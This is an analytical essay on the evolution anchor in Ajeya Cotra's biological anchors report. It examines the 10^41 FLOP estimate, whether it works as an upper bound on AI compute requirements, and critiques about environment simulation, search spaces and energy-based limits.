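Epoch AI's summary swaps two of Cotra's weights, giving the short horizon 15% and the long horizon 20%. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, repeats the error. The short horizon must have 20% for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors to add up to Cotra's 35%. Epoch AI also gives medians of 10^32 FLOP for the short horizon and 10^37 for the long one, which both differ from Cotra's by a factor of ten. Its figures for the evolution anchor match the report.

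### Multiplying out evolution

Under the evolution anchor, researchers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection, and researchers have to start from something like a randomly connected network of a few dozen neurons. The compute required is then the time that animals have had neurons, multiplied by the typical total rate of computation in all their nervous systems.

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 6 × 10^8 years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.

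For the computation at any one moment she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms that live almost everywhere. An online estimate of wild animal numbers puts their population between 10^20 and 10^22, and she takes 10^21. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, and she assumes that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. The sum is

10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s,

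10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra's total covers the whole population of small animals, not just the human line, which Winfield had followed for his lower bound. Cotra calls these animals "our ancestors", but most of the worms alive at any time left no human descendants.

### The comparison with humans

Cotra compares the nematodes with humans, at the other end of the scale. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per person, about 7 × 10^9 people together perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. Humans were far rarer for most of their history, while tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now. She concludes that the typical animal in evolutionary history was very small, and that nematodes give a reasonable average.

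This comparison is a weaker check on 10^25 than it appears. The totals match closely only because of the size of the present human population. Before farming, fewer than 10^7 people were alive, and together they would have performed less than 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the worms' total. The worm and human figures also assume similar amounts of computation per synapse. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm implies a little over one FLOP/s per synapse, and Carlsmith's estimate for the human brain implies between one and ten. If both are a hundred times too low, the two totals will still match.

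The comparison also leaves out the animals between worms and people, and insects could matter a good deal. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's figure for a worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's high estimate of 10^24 insect neurons would give 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times the nematode total. If most insects have only a few thousand neurons, the insect total would be about a tenth of the nematode total. Shulman and Bostrom's generous total of 10^25 neurons for all animals would raise the evolution anchor to about 6 × 10^42 FLOP if the time were not rounded.

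Cotra's figures do not establish Scott Alexander's claim in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that all animals other than nematodes are a rounding error, though he may be right.

The assumption that worm numbers stayed constant matters less. If nematodes were only a tenth as common until plants spread over the land, about 390 million years ago, their average number over the whole period would be about a third lower.

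### How far the total moves

The next table changes one input at a time. The population range comes from Cotra. For the duration, the alternatives are the unrounded 6 × 10^8 years and the "~1 billion years" that she mentions in passing. She gives no range for a worm's FLOP/s, so the table uses one proportional to Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the human brain.

| Input | Cotra's value | Alternatives | Total (FLOP) |
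|---|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at a time | 10^21 | 10^20 to 10^22 | 10^40 to 10^42 |
| Duration in seconds | 10^16 | 1.9 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^41 |
| FLOP/s per animal | 10^4 | 10^2 to 10^6 | 10^39 to 10^43 |
| All three together | | lowest to highest | 10^38 to 3 × 10^44 |

The date of the first neurons therefore has little effect on the estimate, so better fossils would not improve it much. The largest uncertainty is how much computation a tiny nervous system performs, just as the choice of neuron model was the largest in Shulman and Bostrom's calculation. All three inputs are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction by the full amount, so the range in the last row is probably wider than it needs to be. Ahuja and Schmidt re-examined the calculation in *Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* in 2023 and also found that some inputs could vary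 by many orders of magnitude.

Alexander's 2026 essay gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's estimate of 10^41 in the report. He doesn't derive the number, and it exceeds even the highest combination in the table.

Cotra isn't perfectly consistent either. In another passage she puts the computation of all animals together at 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which would make the total for evolution 3 × 10^40. Her point there, that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolution, holds with either figure.

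All these sums cover only activity inside nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that leaving out the animals' surroundings could make them wrong by many orders of magnitude.

### A median in a very wide distribution

The figure of 10^41 FLOP is the median of a distribution much wider than the uncertainty about worms would suggest. Cotra first allows for errors in the duration, the population, the FLOP/s per worm and the efficiency of artificial networks compared with brains. She then multiplies the result by a second distribution, centred on a factor of one, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. If this second distribution were symmetric, it alone would put about a third of the probability outside the range from 10^36 to 10^46 FLOP. Cotra skews it to the left, making amounts far below 10^41 likelier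 than amounts equally far above.

Cotra chose to centre the distribution on evolution's own total, although she had moved the lifetime anchor up by three orders of magnitude and thought there were good reasons to move the evolution anchor down. For example, populations were probably far larger than an efficient search needs, and survival in the wild is a noisy test of ability. She made this choice partly for simplicity, since she had thought about the evolution anchor less than any other.

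She also suspected that the sum might be too low in ways that would take time to correct. Signalling between cells existed before true neurons, and for animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. She admits that leaving the centre at 10^41 was "an easy fudge" to make up for this. Lowering it by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor at 10^38, which she found odd because the evolution anchor is supposed to represent a world in which training methods work worse than the standard ones.

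Cotra's total, unlike her formula for neural networks, does not depend on the size of the finished model. A project could use 10^41 FLOP to train a model a thousand times larger than the brain, a smaller model on far more data, or a model that grows during training, as animal brains did over evolutionary time.

### What better algorithms do to the evolution anchor

The compute requirement falls as algorithms improve, and Cotra allows a larger total drop for the evolution anchor than for any other. Its requirement halves every two years and can fall by at most five orders of magnitude by 2100, from 10^41 to 10^36 FLOP. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* puts the same limit at 0.001% of the 2020 requirement. Five orders of magnitude is between 16 and 17 halvings, so at a steady pace the requirement would reach the limit after about 33 years.

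Her main evidence for these rates was a study of image classifiers. The compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because many researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark and nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast, and according to Alexander, her estimate of it turned out to be the error that most affected the result.

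Under the report's assumptions about prices and spending, the evolution anchor contributes little to the headline forecast. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^41 FLOP would have cost 10^24 dollars in 2020. If algorithms and hardware both improve as far as Cotra allows, the requirement falls to 10^36 FLOP, a dollar buys 10^23 FLOP, and the training run costs $10 trillion. The United States produced about $21 trillion in 2020. If its economy grew by 3% a year until 2100, 1% of annual output would be about $2 trillion, only a fifth of the cost.

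A factor of five is small in a distribution this wide, so slightly less than half of the distribution would be affordable by 2100. The evolution anchor has a weight of 10%, so it contributes somewhat under five percentage points to the 78% probability that Cotra gives to transformative AI this century.

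## What it means to call the estimate an upper bound

Cotra gives the evolution anchor only 10% of her probability, but other writers rely much more heavily on the figure of 10^41 FLOP, as an upper bound on the compute that general intelligence requires. The requirement is probably lower than this, but it could turn out to be higher, which a strict upper bound would rule out. Karnofsky calls bounds of this kind "soft" in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which answers a critique by Yudkowsky.

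### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The count of 10^41 FLOP covers the computation that produced human intelligence.
2. The same amount of computation would probably produce such intelligence again.
3. Engineers can search for intelligent designs at least as efficiently as natural selection did.

If all three premises are true, about 10^41 FLOP would probably be enough for engineers to produce general intelligence. The next three sections test them in this order.

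A simple formula shows how errors in the three premises would combine:

compute required ≈ 10^41 × m × r / g.

Here m is the ratio of the computation that mattered to the computation counted in nervous systems, r is the number of Earth-sized attempts natural selection would typically need, and g is how many times more efficiently engineers search than natural selection does. Suppose simulating the animals' surroundings multiplies the computation by 1,000 (m = 1,000) and only one Earth in 100 produces intelligence (r = 100). Then 10^41 FLOP is enough only if g is at least 100,000. Strong evidence that engineers search that efficiently could therefore support the upper bound even if the count is incomplete and intelligence rarely evolves.

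The argument doesn't require anybody to copy evolution. In a passage that Karnofsky's reply quotes, Cotra writes that once one route to transformative AI is affordable, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route". The conclusion can therefore be true even if a premise is false. For example, neural networks might reach general intelligence with 10^34 FLOP even if the evolution of humans was a fluke. If each of the three premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.8^3, or about 51%, and the conclusion is at least that likely.

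### A central guess, a ceiling and a date

Cotra uses the figure as a central guess in her own forecast. She expected some machine learning researchers to argue that transformative AI needs substantially more computation than all animal brains have performed. She disagreed but thought the evolution anchor should give the possibility substantial weight, so she put half of the anchor's probability above 10^41. That half is 5% of her total probability, and she reserved another 10% for the case in which none of her anchors is enough. At least 15% of her probability is therefore above evolution's total.

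A commenter under Karnofsky's reply describes the reserved 10% as the chance that even 10^70 FLOP would not be enough with the ideas of 2020. The commenter suggests this could happen if researchers lacked suitable training data and environments, or if intelligence needed a design that brute evolutionary search cannot find. The second suggestion only makes sense if evolution found the human brain through extreme luck.

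In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky treats the figure as part of an upper bound. He contrasts Cotra's report with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. Her report leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, and he thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by the brute-force trial and error whose compute the report estimates. He uses the report to judge which beliefs are hard to defend. If compute will eventually be plentiful even by conservative estimates, someone who expects no transformative AI for centuries has to explain what else will prevent it.

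Cotra was more cautious about the direction of the error. The possibility of a route that needs less compute suggests that her probabilities were too low, and some of her technical advisors were fairly confident that they were. But she also saw distortions that pushed the probabilities up, and she read the forecast as a rough central estimate. She expected its probabilities to be too high for years as close as 2025, because researchers would have had little time to solve problems other than compute, and too low for 2075, because somebody would probably have found a different path by then.

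Yudkowsky rejects even a soft bound for the neural-network anchors, arguing that a much larger network of the existing kind might not work at all. This objection applies less to the evolution anchor, because natural selection did produce intelligence.

Karnofsky also uses evolution's total computation to argue for a date. He wrote that by 2100 it should be affordable "to do as many computations as all animals in history combined". He means to persuade even people who think that human brains reason in ways that current AI methods can never match. He argues that researchers should be able to rediscover whatever is special about the brain by rerunning the whole history of natural selection. He considers the evolution anchor very conservative, yet the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is still about 50% under it.

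Karnofsky's own probability for 2100 was two in three. He based it partly on compute, but he also expected a lot of progress on algorithms and training data, because eighty years is longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote. He could sympathise with an estimate of one in three, or of 80% to 90%, but had trouble seeing how anyone could justify a number outside that range.

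However, the claim about 2100 is not literally true on Cotra's assumptions. The largest project in that year could perform only about 2 × 10^35 FLOP, one part in 500,000 of what animals' nervous systems performed, and the anchor gives close to even odds only because she also assumes better algorithms. The upper bound requires only that engineers match natural selection, but an even chance by 2100 requires them to beat it by five or six orders of magnitude. That may well be realistic, but someone who doubts that anyone will find much better algorithms has no reason to accept the date.

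*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* treats the evolution anchor as the most pessimistic case in Cotra's report and reads its probability curve as reaching 50% in about 2090. The curve is nearly flat after that, because computing prices and algorithms have reached their assumed limits and only economic growth still adds to what a project can afford.

### Spreading belief evenly below the ceiling

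An upper bound on the compute requirement leaves open how far below it the requirement lies. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo addressed this with a deliberately naive calculation. He took evolution's total as a loose upper bound and assigned an 85% probability to the requirement falling below it, divided equally among the orders of magnitude between the largest existing training runs and 10^41.

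In 2020 the most advanced language model, GPT-3, had taken about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten. Counting from 10^24 leaves 17 orders of magnitude, so each gets

85% / 17 = 5%.

The probability that the requirement is between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP is then 5%, the same as for 10^40 to 10^41. The remaining 15% is the probability that the requirement is above the upper bound.

Kokotajlo used this to question how little weight Cotra gave to the lifetime anchor. The five orders of magnitude from 10^24 to 10^29 together get 25%, whereas Cotra gives the lifetime anchor 5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to her, because her 5% is the probability of one hypothesis about what determines the requirement, and some of the probability from her other anchors, particularly the short-horizon one, also falls below 10^29. Still, her total for that range is probably well under 25%, since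 the medians of all her other anchors are at 10^31 or higher.

With an even spread, each tenfold increase in effective compute raises the chance that the largest project has enough by five percentage points. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since 2020. According to an Astral Codex Ten essay, the 2020 forecast assumed that effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 22 months. The same essay puts the actual growth at a factor of 10.7 a year, which shortens that to a little less than 12 months.

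The spread also has to change as training runs grow. Suppose effective compute rises by six orders of magnitude and transformative AI doesn't arrive. If compute was the only obstacle, this rules out the lowest 30% of the distribution. The 55% still below the ceiling becomes 55/70, or 79%, and each of the remaining 11 orders of magnitude now gets about 7%. The probability that the requirement is above 10^41 rises from 15% to 21%. Each failure therefore raises both the probability of success at the next order of magnitude and the probability that the ceiling is wrong.

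### If evolution had taken 10^60 operations

Yudkowsky put evolution's computation at 10^43 operations, a hundred times Cotra's figure, and called it irrelevant. In his reply, Karnofsky accepted that one could reasonably reject 10^43 as a median estimate, but not that it has no relevance at all. In the online discussion that followed, a commenter who sided with Yudkowsky asked what would change if the report had said 10^60 instead of 10^43, and thought that nothing important would.

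Part of the objection was that no one will perform 10^43 operations soon. At six billion operations per joule, that would take all the energy the Sun emits in about seven weeks. If AI is certain to arrive long before anyone can build a machine that powerful, it's natural to ask why it matters whether the machine could rerun evolution.

A defender of the bound answered with a thought experiment. Suppose every country bans AI experiments that use more than ten times the compute of today's largest, and someone then proves that a hundred times would be enough for human-level AI. The proof should make people expect human-level AI sooner, even though the ban rules out an experiment that large. If a hundred times is enough, ten times might be too, perhaps after a decade of research.

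The commenter replied that this works only because the gap is so small. Tenfold reductions in compute are common in software, but a ten-billion-fold reduction usually requires a completely different kind of algorithm, and then the compute the old algorithm needs is no longer a guide to what the new one needs. On this view, a figure of 10^43 operations for brute-force evolution is no more informative about a clever method that takes 10^30 than a figure of 10^70 would be.

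Another participant answered the question about 10^60 with arithmetic. A typical order of magnitude gets about 5% of the probability if the upper limit is 20 orders of magnitude above existing training runs, and about 2.5% if it is 40 above. This halves the chance that the next tenfold increase in compute is enough, which the participant considered a large change. The numbers are rounded, since 10^60 is about 37 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training run. Unlike Kokotajlo's calculation, this one leaves no probability above the limit.

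The size of the effect depends on how someone uses the figure. The next table compares Cotra's 10^41 with a figure a million times higher and with 10^60. The first and last rows rest on the assumption that the anchor's distribution is symmetric, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. All other assumptions are unchanged.

| Use of the figure | 10^41 | 10^47 | 10^60 |
|---|---|---|---|
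| Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2100, with 10% on evolution | 78% | about 75% | about 74% |
| Share of each order of magnitude, with 85% spread evenly from 10^24 | 5% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| Probability by 2100 for someone who accepts only the evolution anchor | about 45% | about 10% | close to 0 |

The commenter was therefore nearly right about Cotra's forecast, which depends mostly on the other anchors. But for a sceptic who accepts only the evolution anchor, raising the figure to 10^60 leaves no case for expecting transformative AI this century. Even an error of a factor of a million, which would hardly affect Cotra's result, would remove most of that case.

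### Why an even spread, and why between these ends?

The participant who gave the arithmetic defended an even spread as a starting point for someone who knows only that a number lies between two limits. If 10^43 FLOP would be enough for a task and 10^23 would not, the first guess should be a 50% chance that 10^33 is enough, and other evidence can then change that guess.

Spreading the probability evenly over amounts of FLOP, rather than over orders of magnitude, would put 90% of it between 10^40 and 10^41. Orders of magnitude are a sensible choice because budgets, chip prices and algorithms tend to improve by multiplication. But the participant who defended an even spread over orders of magnitude would abandon it for a much wider range. Told that something is possible with 2^(2^100) FLOP but not with 2^(2^10), this participant would guess 2^(2^50), although the midpoint in orders of magnitude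 is about 2^(2^99). The same participant also thought that an unknown number is more likely to be between 10^11 and 10^16 than between 10^26 and 10^31. Applied to compute requirements, that intuition would give the lower orders of magnitude somewhat more than an equal share.

The two sides also disagreed about how closely the compute requirements of different algorithms are related. The commenter who had asked about 10^60 saw no reason why a limit derived from an unrelated method should apply to neural networks, since their progress could simply level off before they reached general intelligence. The other participant replied that in traditional computer science, such as in problems about networks of connected points, a very slow algorithm is often an important sign that a problem is solvable. Reductions from 10^40 to 10^30 operations, for example, seemed routine there. The participant thought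 the same was probably true of machine learning but had much less data on it.

Both have a point. What matters is how much compute the most efficient method anyone finds would need, so a higher estimate for evolution is no direct evidence against neural networks, and Cotra's medium-horizon anchor would stay at 3 × 10^34 FLOP. But the upper bound also limits how wrong such estimates can be. The neural-network anchors already span much of the range up to 10^41. If evolution had needed 10^60, it would be easier to believe that all of them were far too low. The 5% and 2.5% figures therefore apply to someone who has no other evidence, and the more a person trusts the neural-network estimates, the less the value of the upper bound should matter.

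The lower end of the range is not a natural limit either. GPT-3 did not transform the world, but that shows only that one design fell short at about 10^23 FLOP. A better design might have needed less. Cotra marked down the low values, so her distribution rises gradually from the bottom, whereas Kokotajlo's starts abruptly at 5%.

The inputs to Cotra's calculation allow a ceiling anywhere from about 10^38 to 3 × 10^44 FLOP. If 85% of the probability lies below the ceiling, each order of magnitude gets about 6% with the lowest ceiling and 4% with the highest, so errors in counting worms make little difference to the even spread. The 85% is a judgement about whether the argument from evolution works, and isn't calculated. Someone who gave 10^41 FLOP only a 42% chance of being enough would assign about 2.5% to each order of magnitude, almost exactly what Kokotajlo would get by raising the ceiling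 to 10^60 FLOP.

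## Whether counting neurons leaves out most of the computation

The argument for an upper bound assumes that Cotra's 10^41 FLOP covers the computation that produced human intelligence. Her count includes only the activity of nervous systems, which depends on what reaches the animals' senses. Rerunning evolution on a computer would therefore also require simulating the animals' environment. Sempere illustrates this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. A computer running AlphaGo has to keep track of the board as well as run the neural network, because the network needs a position to evaluate. A Go board takes almost no compute to simulate, but an animal's environment includes soil, water, weather, food and all the other animals nearby.

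Sempere finds the rest of the argument convincing. He thinks that literally rerunning evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as humans, so he minds that the estimate leaves out part of the computation. Misha Yagudin, with whom he discussed the post, thought the importance of the omission depended on its size. An extra 10% would be within the model's precision, a factor of ten would be a mistake, and a factor of 10^10 would be a disaster.

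### From Minecraft to the atmosphere

Nobody knows how rich a simulated world has to be before intelligence can evolve in it. Sempere suggests a range from the computer game Minecraft, which needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a world as large as Earth, simulated as precisely as weather models simulate the atmosphere. He mentions a supercomputer built for such models that performs 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

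Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* converts examples like these into totals in its review of criticisms. Running the Minecraft hardware for Cotra's 10^16 seconds adds 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Using an older machine, Japan's Earth Simulator, for the atmosphere adds 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to Cotra's total of 10^41. Even the supercomputer that Sempere mentions would add only 6 × 10^32, less than a hundred-millionth of that total.

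These additions are overestimates in one respect, because a simulation can run faster than real time. By Ahuja and Schmidt's figures, the Earth Simulator needed about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate a day of weather, or 5 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, which is about the same as Minecraft.

But neither example is a world that 10^21 worms could live in. The Minecraft hardware renders the surroundings of one player, and a weather model divides the air into blocks far larger than any animal. The examples show that some simulated worlds take little compute, but a world in which intelligence could evolve might take far more.

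### What Cotra assumed about environments

Cotra had considered this problem, but she added no term for the environment because she assumed, for all her anchors, that running the model takes the overwhelming majority of the training compute. This is clearly true of a model that learns from text, images or video. She was less sure about a model that has to learn in a simulated world with complex physics or other creatures, but she thought the assumption probably held there too. Her evidence was that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and that larger models could probably still improve on the same games. If the model has to interact with other intelligent agents, those can be copies of itself.

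If simulating the environment takes about as much compute as running the model, the total only doubles. However, game designers build their worlds to run on little compute, and no such game has produced general intelligence. A commenter on Sempere's Effective Altruism Forum post suggested that a project on the scale of the evolution anchor might let an AI play fairly simple games for an enormously long time. That might work, but natural selection is not a precedent for it.

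Another participant thought that training data could replace a complex environment with almost no extra computation. The objection was that recorded data can't respond to what a learner does, so someone would have to collect the result of every action the learner might try. AlphaGo began by imitating expert players, but it then improved by playing simulated games against itself, and the next version skipped the imitation. Go is an easy environment to simulate, though, because its rules take very little computation and the program's opponent, a copy of itself, supplies most of the complexity.

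### How much environment fits into the estimate

In the most detailed reply, a commenter calculated how rich a world could be without changing Cotra's total much. Her worms perform 10^25 FLOP per simulated second. Another 4 × 10^24 for their surroundings would raise this by 40%, which hardly matters in an estimate that is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so this allows

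4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10^14 m² = 8 × 10^9 FLOP/s per square metre,

or roughly 10^10. A square with ten-metre sides would get nearly 10^12 FLOP/s, about as much as a high-end graphics card provides. The commenter thought this was probably enough, and certainly enough for very detailed physics. A smaller planet with more habitable land would need less, as would a program that spent little on empty areas.

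Dividing the allowance among Cotra's 10^21 worms, or two million per square metre, leaves only 4,000 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings. A computer could use this to track a hundred quantities around the worm, such as temperatures and chemical concentrations, updating each one ten times a second with four operations per update. That might be enough for a crude environment, but not for realistic wet soil. If each worm's surroundings were given 10^11 FLOP/s, the speed of a modest graphics card, the environment would need 10^32 FLOP/s, and the total would rise by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP.

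The commenter doubted that worms matter so much and preferred to give a graphics card to each human-sized creature. With ten billion such creatures, each would get about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. This is less than the 10^15 FLOP/s of a human brain, whereas a worm's graphics card would do ten million times as much computation as the worm. Simulating the environment therefore adds relatively little computation for animals with large brains, but could add a great deal for the tiny animals that dominate Cotra's count.

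If worms matter too little to need detailed surroundings, it's hard to see why all their neurons should count towards the 10^41. Simulating the few humans alive before farming, even in near-photorealistic surroundings, would take only about a thousandth of the computation Cotra allows for worms. Dropping the worms would make the whole estimate much smaller, and anyone who keeps them has to decide what kind of world they need.

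### Running time and the cost of physics

Sempere was not sure that a computer could divide the world into separate squares, because animals and objects move between them. He also worried that giving busy areas more computation would make the world inconsistent or use too much memory. Interactions among many creatures would make it harder to split the work across parallel processors.

This could make a rerun very slow even on a machine with plenty of FLOP/s. To simulate 6 × 10^8 years in one year, a computer has to finish each simulated second in 1.7 billionths of a second, during which light travels half a metre. If the computer is 100 metres across and a signal has to cross it once per simulated second, the rerun takes at least 200 years. The delay could be shorter, since animals mostly affect their neighbours and engineers could simulate neighbouring places on neighbouring chips.

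The commenter replied that the time was irrelevant to the thought experiment, which is about whether the computation would work if somebody performed it. This is a good answer if the aim is an upper bound on compute, but it is less helpful to someone who wants a date, like Karnofsky. The commenter agreed that a project with enough compute in about 2090 might still have to wait dozens of years for the result.

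Another participant pointed out that the cost of simulating environments may not fall as fast as the cost of training. Cotra's assumed progress, which cuts the cost of the neurons to 10^36 FLOP by 2100, comes from work on image classifiers and has little to do with the physics of soil. The commenter's environment costs

4 × 10^24 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 4 × 10^40 FLOP.

If nobody finds a more efficient way to simulate it by 2100, an environment that added 40% to the computation in 2020 would then require 40,000 times as much computation as the neurons. That would be 200,000 times more than the largest project could perform.

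Assuming no progress is too pessimistic, but software can improve slowly. A commenter under *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* mentions a rule of thumb that better compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, double software's speed only every 18 years. At that rate, 80 years of progress would cut the computation needed to simulate the environment by a factor of about 22, and it would still be about 9,000 times what the project could perform. Simulation methods might well improve faster than compilers, especially if researchers learn which details they can leave out. Someone who accepts only the evolution anchor would need simulation methods to improve nearly as much as training methods do.

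The commenter who had argued that simulating the environment would take little compute eventually accepted much of this. Adding a few orders of magnitude to the estimate would barely change the forecasts of people who use evolution's computation as a loose upper bound, but it could add decades or even centuries to the forecasts of people who put most of their probability on it.

### Bodies and the space of brain designs

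Jennifer Lin's April 2022 critique, *a review of the bio anchors report*, adds two requirements. Besides an environment that resembles Earth over the course of evolution, a rerun needs a way to connect brains to that environment, such as simulated bodies with senses and limbs, and a space of brain designs to search. Given the state of virtual reality, Lin doesn't expect the environment and bodies to hold up progress, but she thinks they could take up a significant share of the total compute.

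More FLOP won't help if the space of designs being searched leaves out the ones that work. Natural selection varied genes that control how a brain grows, but engineers would have to decide what their program is allowed to vary. Lin thinks the space natural selection explored was much larger than the space of algorithms available in 2020, in ways nobody knows how to specify. Brains mix signals that run forwards and backwards, they seem to update their activity by more complicated rules than artificial networks do, and their structure changes during an animal's life.

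She suggests that the compute needed to try every design in a suitable space could serve as an upper bound. That bound would be enormous. With n neurons there are n(n − 1) possible one-way connections, each present or absent, so the number of wiring diagrams is 2^(n(n−1)). Twelve neurons allow about 5 × 10^39 diagrams and thirteen allow about 10^47. The worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, allows more than 10^27,000. Natural selection reached the human brain through small changes to designs that already worked, without trying every diagram. The compute needed for a rerun therefore depends on whether engineers can set up a space in which small changes lead to useful designs.

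A commenter under Lin's post restated the disagreement in terms of probability. The brain might have a special design outside the space of current algorithms, and engineers imitating evolution might exclude it by mistake, or search a space so large that even 10^44 FLOP would not find it. In the commenter's paraphrase, Lin gave this about a 50% chance and Cotra about 10%, while the commenter thought 5% was generous. Lin agreed with the description and added that this probability could matter more to timelines than everything else in the calculation.

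Her point holds up when applied to Cotra's forecast. Cotra assigns a 10% probability to none of her anchors being enough. Raising that to 50%, and shrinking the other weights in proportion, lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 78% to about 43%. Raising evolution's total to 10^60 FLOP barely changes the forecast. AI progress since the 2010s seems to support the commenter, because fairly general designs have kept improving with more compute. But that is evidence about neural networks, and doesn't show that anyone could specify a good search space for rerunning evolution.

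### Every atom

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by meanderingmoose, argues that the count should include everything down to the level of molecules, which would make it far larger. During an animal's life, activity in its neurons changes the brain that is learning, so it makes sense for Cotra's lifetime anchor to count only neurons. Evolution, however, improves DNA. What an animal learns affects the next generation's DNA only through survival and reproduction, which also depend on its heart, its digestion and its surroundings, so neurons have no "privileged position" in evolution.

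The calculation allows one FLOP per second for each atom:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment = 10^44 atoms,

10^44 atoms × 1 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^60 FLOP.

The post gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 FLOP, but neither figure follows from these inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt treat 10^70 as a probable typo and use 10^60, which is still 10^19 times Cotra's total.

Taken literally, even 10^60 is much too low. The oceans alone contain about 10^47 atoms, and molecular simulations usually advance about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step. Ahuja and Schmidt add that the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms, since every atom affects the others. They also point out that the factor of a million for other life has no stated basis.

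The bigger weakness is in the step from DNA to molecules. In a genetic algorithm, copying a genome with occasional errors takes very few operations and no chemistry. Hearts affect survival, but a simulation needs them only to the extent that differences between hearts change which brains are passed on. One number for the oxygen supply might be enough. The argument shows that natural selection depended on more than neurons, but not that a rerun would have to include every atom.

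The author concludes from the calculation only that, if larger versions of existing AI models are not enough, nobody can say much about timelines except that transformative AI will take a long time. The author sees little reason to think that developers will need anything like this much compute, because human brains already provide working examples of general intelligence.

### A limit from Earth's energy

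Ege Erdil, a forecaster who also worked on the question of evolutionary luck, treats the whole planet as a computer with a limited energy supply. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least

E = kT ln 2

joules, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 3 K, close to the temperature of empty space, this is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules a year from the Sun, enough for roughly 10^47 erasures. As Ahuja and Schmidt report it, Erdil then makes these deductions:

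| Reason for the deduction | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| One FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures | 2 to 3 |
| Physical systems use far more energy than Landauer's minimum | 4 to 5 |
| Most of Earth's energy has no part in evolution | 2 to 3 |
| Earth's surface is at about 300 K and not 3 K | 2 |
| Total | 10 to 13 |

This leaves between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36, which over a billion years gives 10^45 FLOP. The full range is 10^43 to 10^46, so his figure is towards the high end, as an upper bound should be. In an online discussion he said that a loose bound is much easier to justify than a tight one when nobody understands the physical computation very well.

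Winfield estimates that living things capture 3,000 exajoules of energy a year, less than a thousandth of what Earth takes in. By that estimate, Erdil's deduction for energy that life never used could have been a full three orders of magnitude.

### The ceilings that Ahuja and Schmidt propose

Ahuja and Schmidt thought that Erdil's approach bounded evolution's computation more reliably than Cotra's, and they tried to tighten it. They reasoned that a human gets more computation from each joule than Earth does on average, because most of the energy that reaches Earth does no computing. Converting the planet's whole energy supply at human efficiency should therefore give an upper bound. They calculated human efficiency once from the whole body's energy use and once from the brain's alone, which gave upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, both below Cotra's 10^41.

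These ceilings do not follow from the stated method. Macmillan's *Energy needs and expenditures can be measured*, part of a biology textbook, puts an average man's energy use at 82 watts. At Open Philanthropy's 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, each FLOP costs the body 8.2 × 10^-14 joules. Over a billion years Earth takes in 4 × 10^33 joules, so the ceiling should be

4 × 10^33 J ÷ (8.2 × 10^-14 J per FLOP) ≈ 5 × 10^46 FLOP.

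The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so its ceiling is about 2 × 10^47. The table compares these results with the published ones.

| Conversion from energy to FLOP | Published lower bound | Published best guess | Published upper bound | Upper bound recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | 6.2 × 10^35 | 6.2 × 10^41 | 6.2 × 10^46 | 1.4 × 10^54 (bit erasures at 300 K) |
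| Human body | 1.8 × 10^35 | 1.8 × 10^37 | 1.7 × 10^40 | 5 × 10^46 |
| Human brain | 1.7 × 10^36 | 8.7 × 10^37 | 6.1 × 10^40 | 2 × 10^47 |

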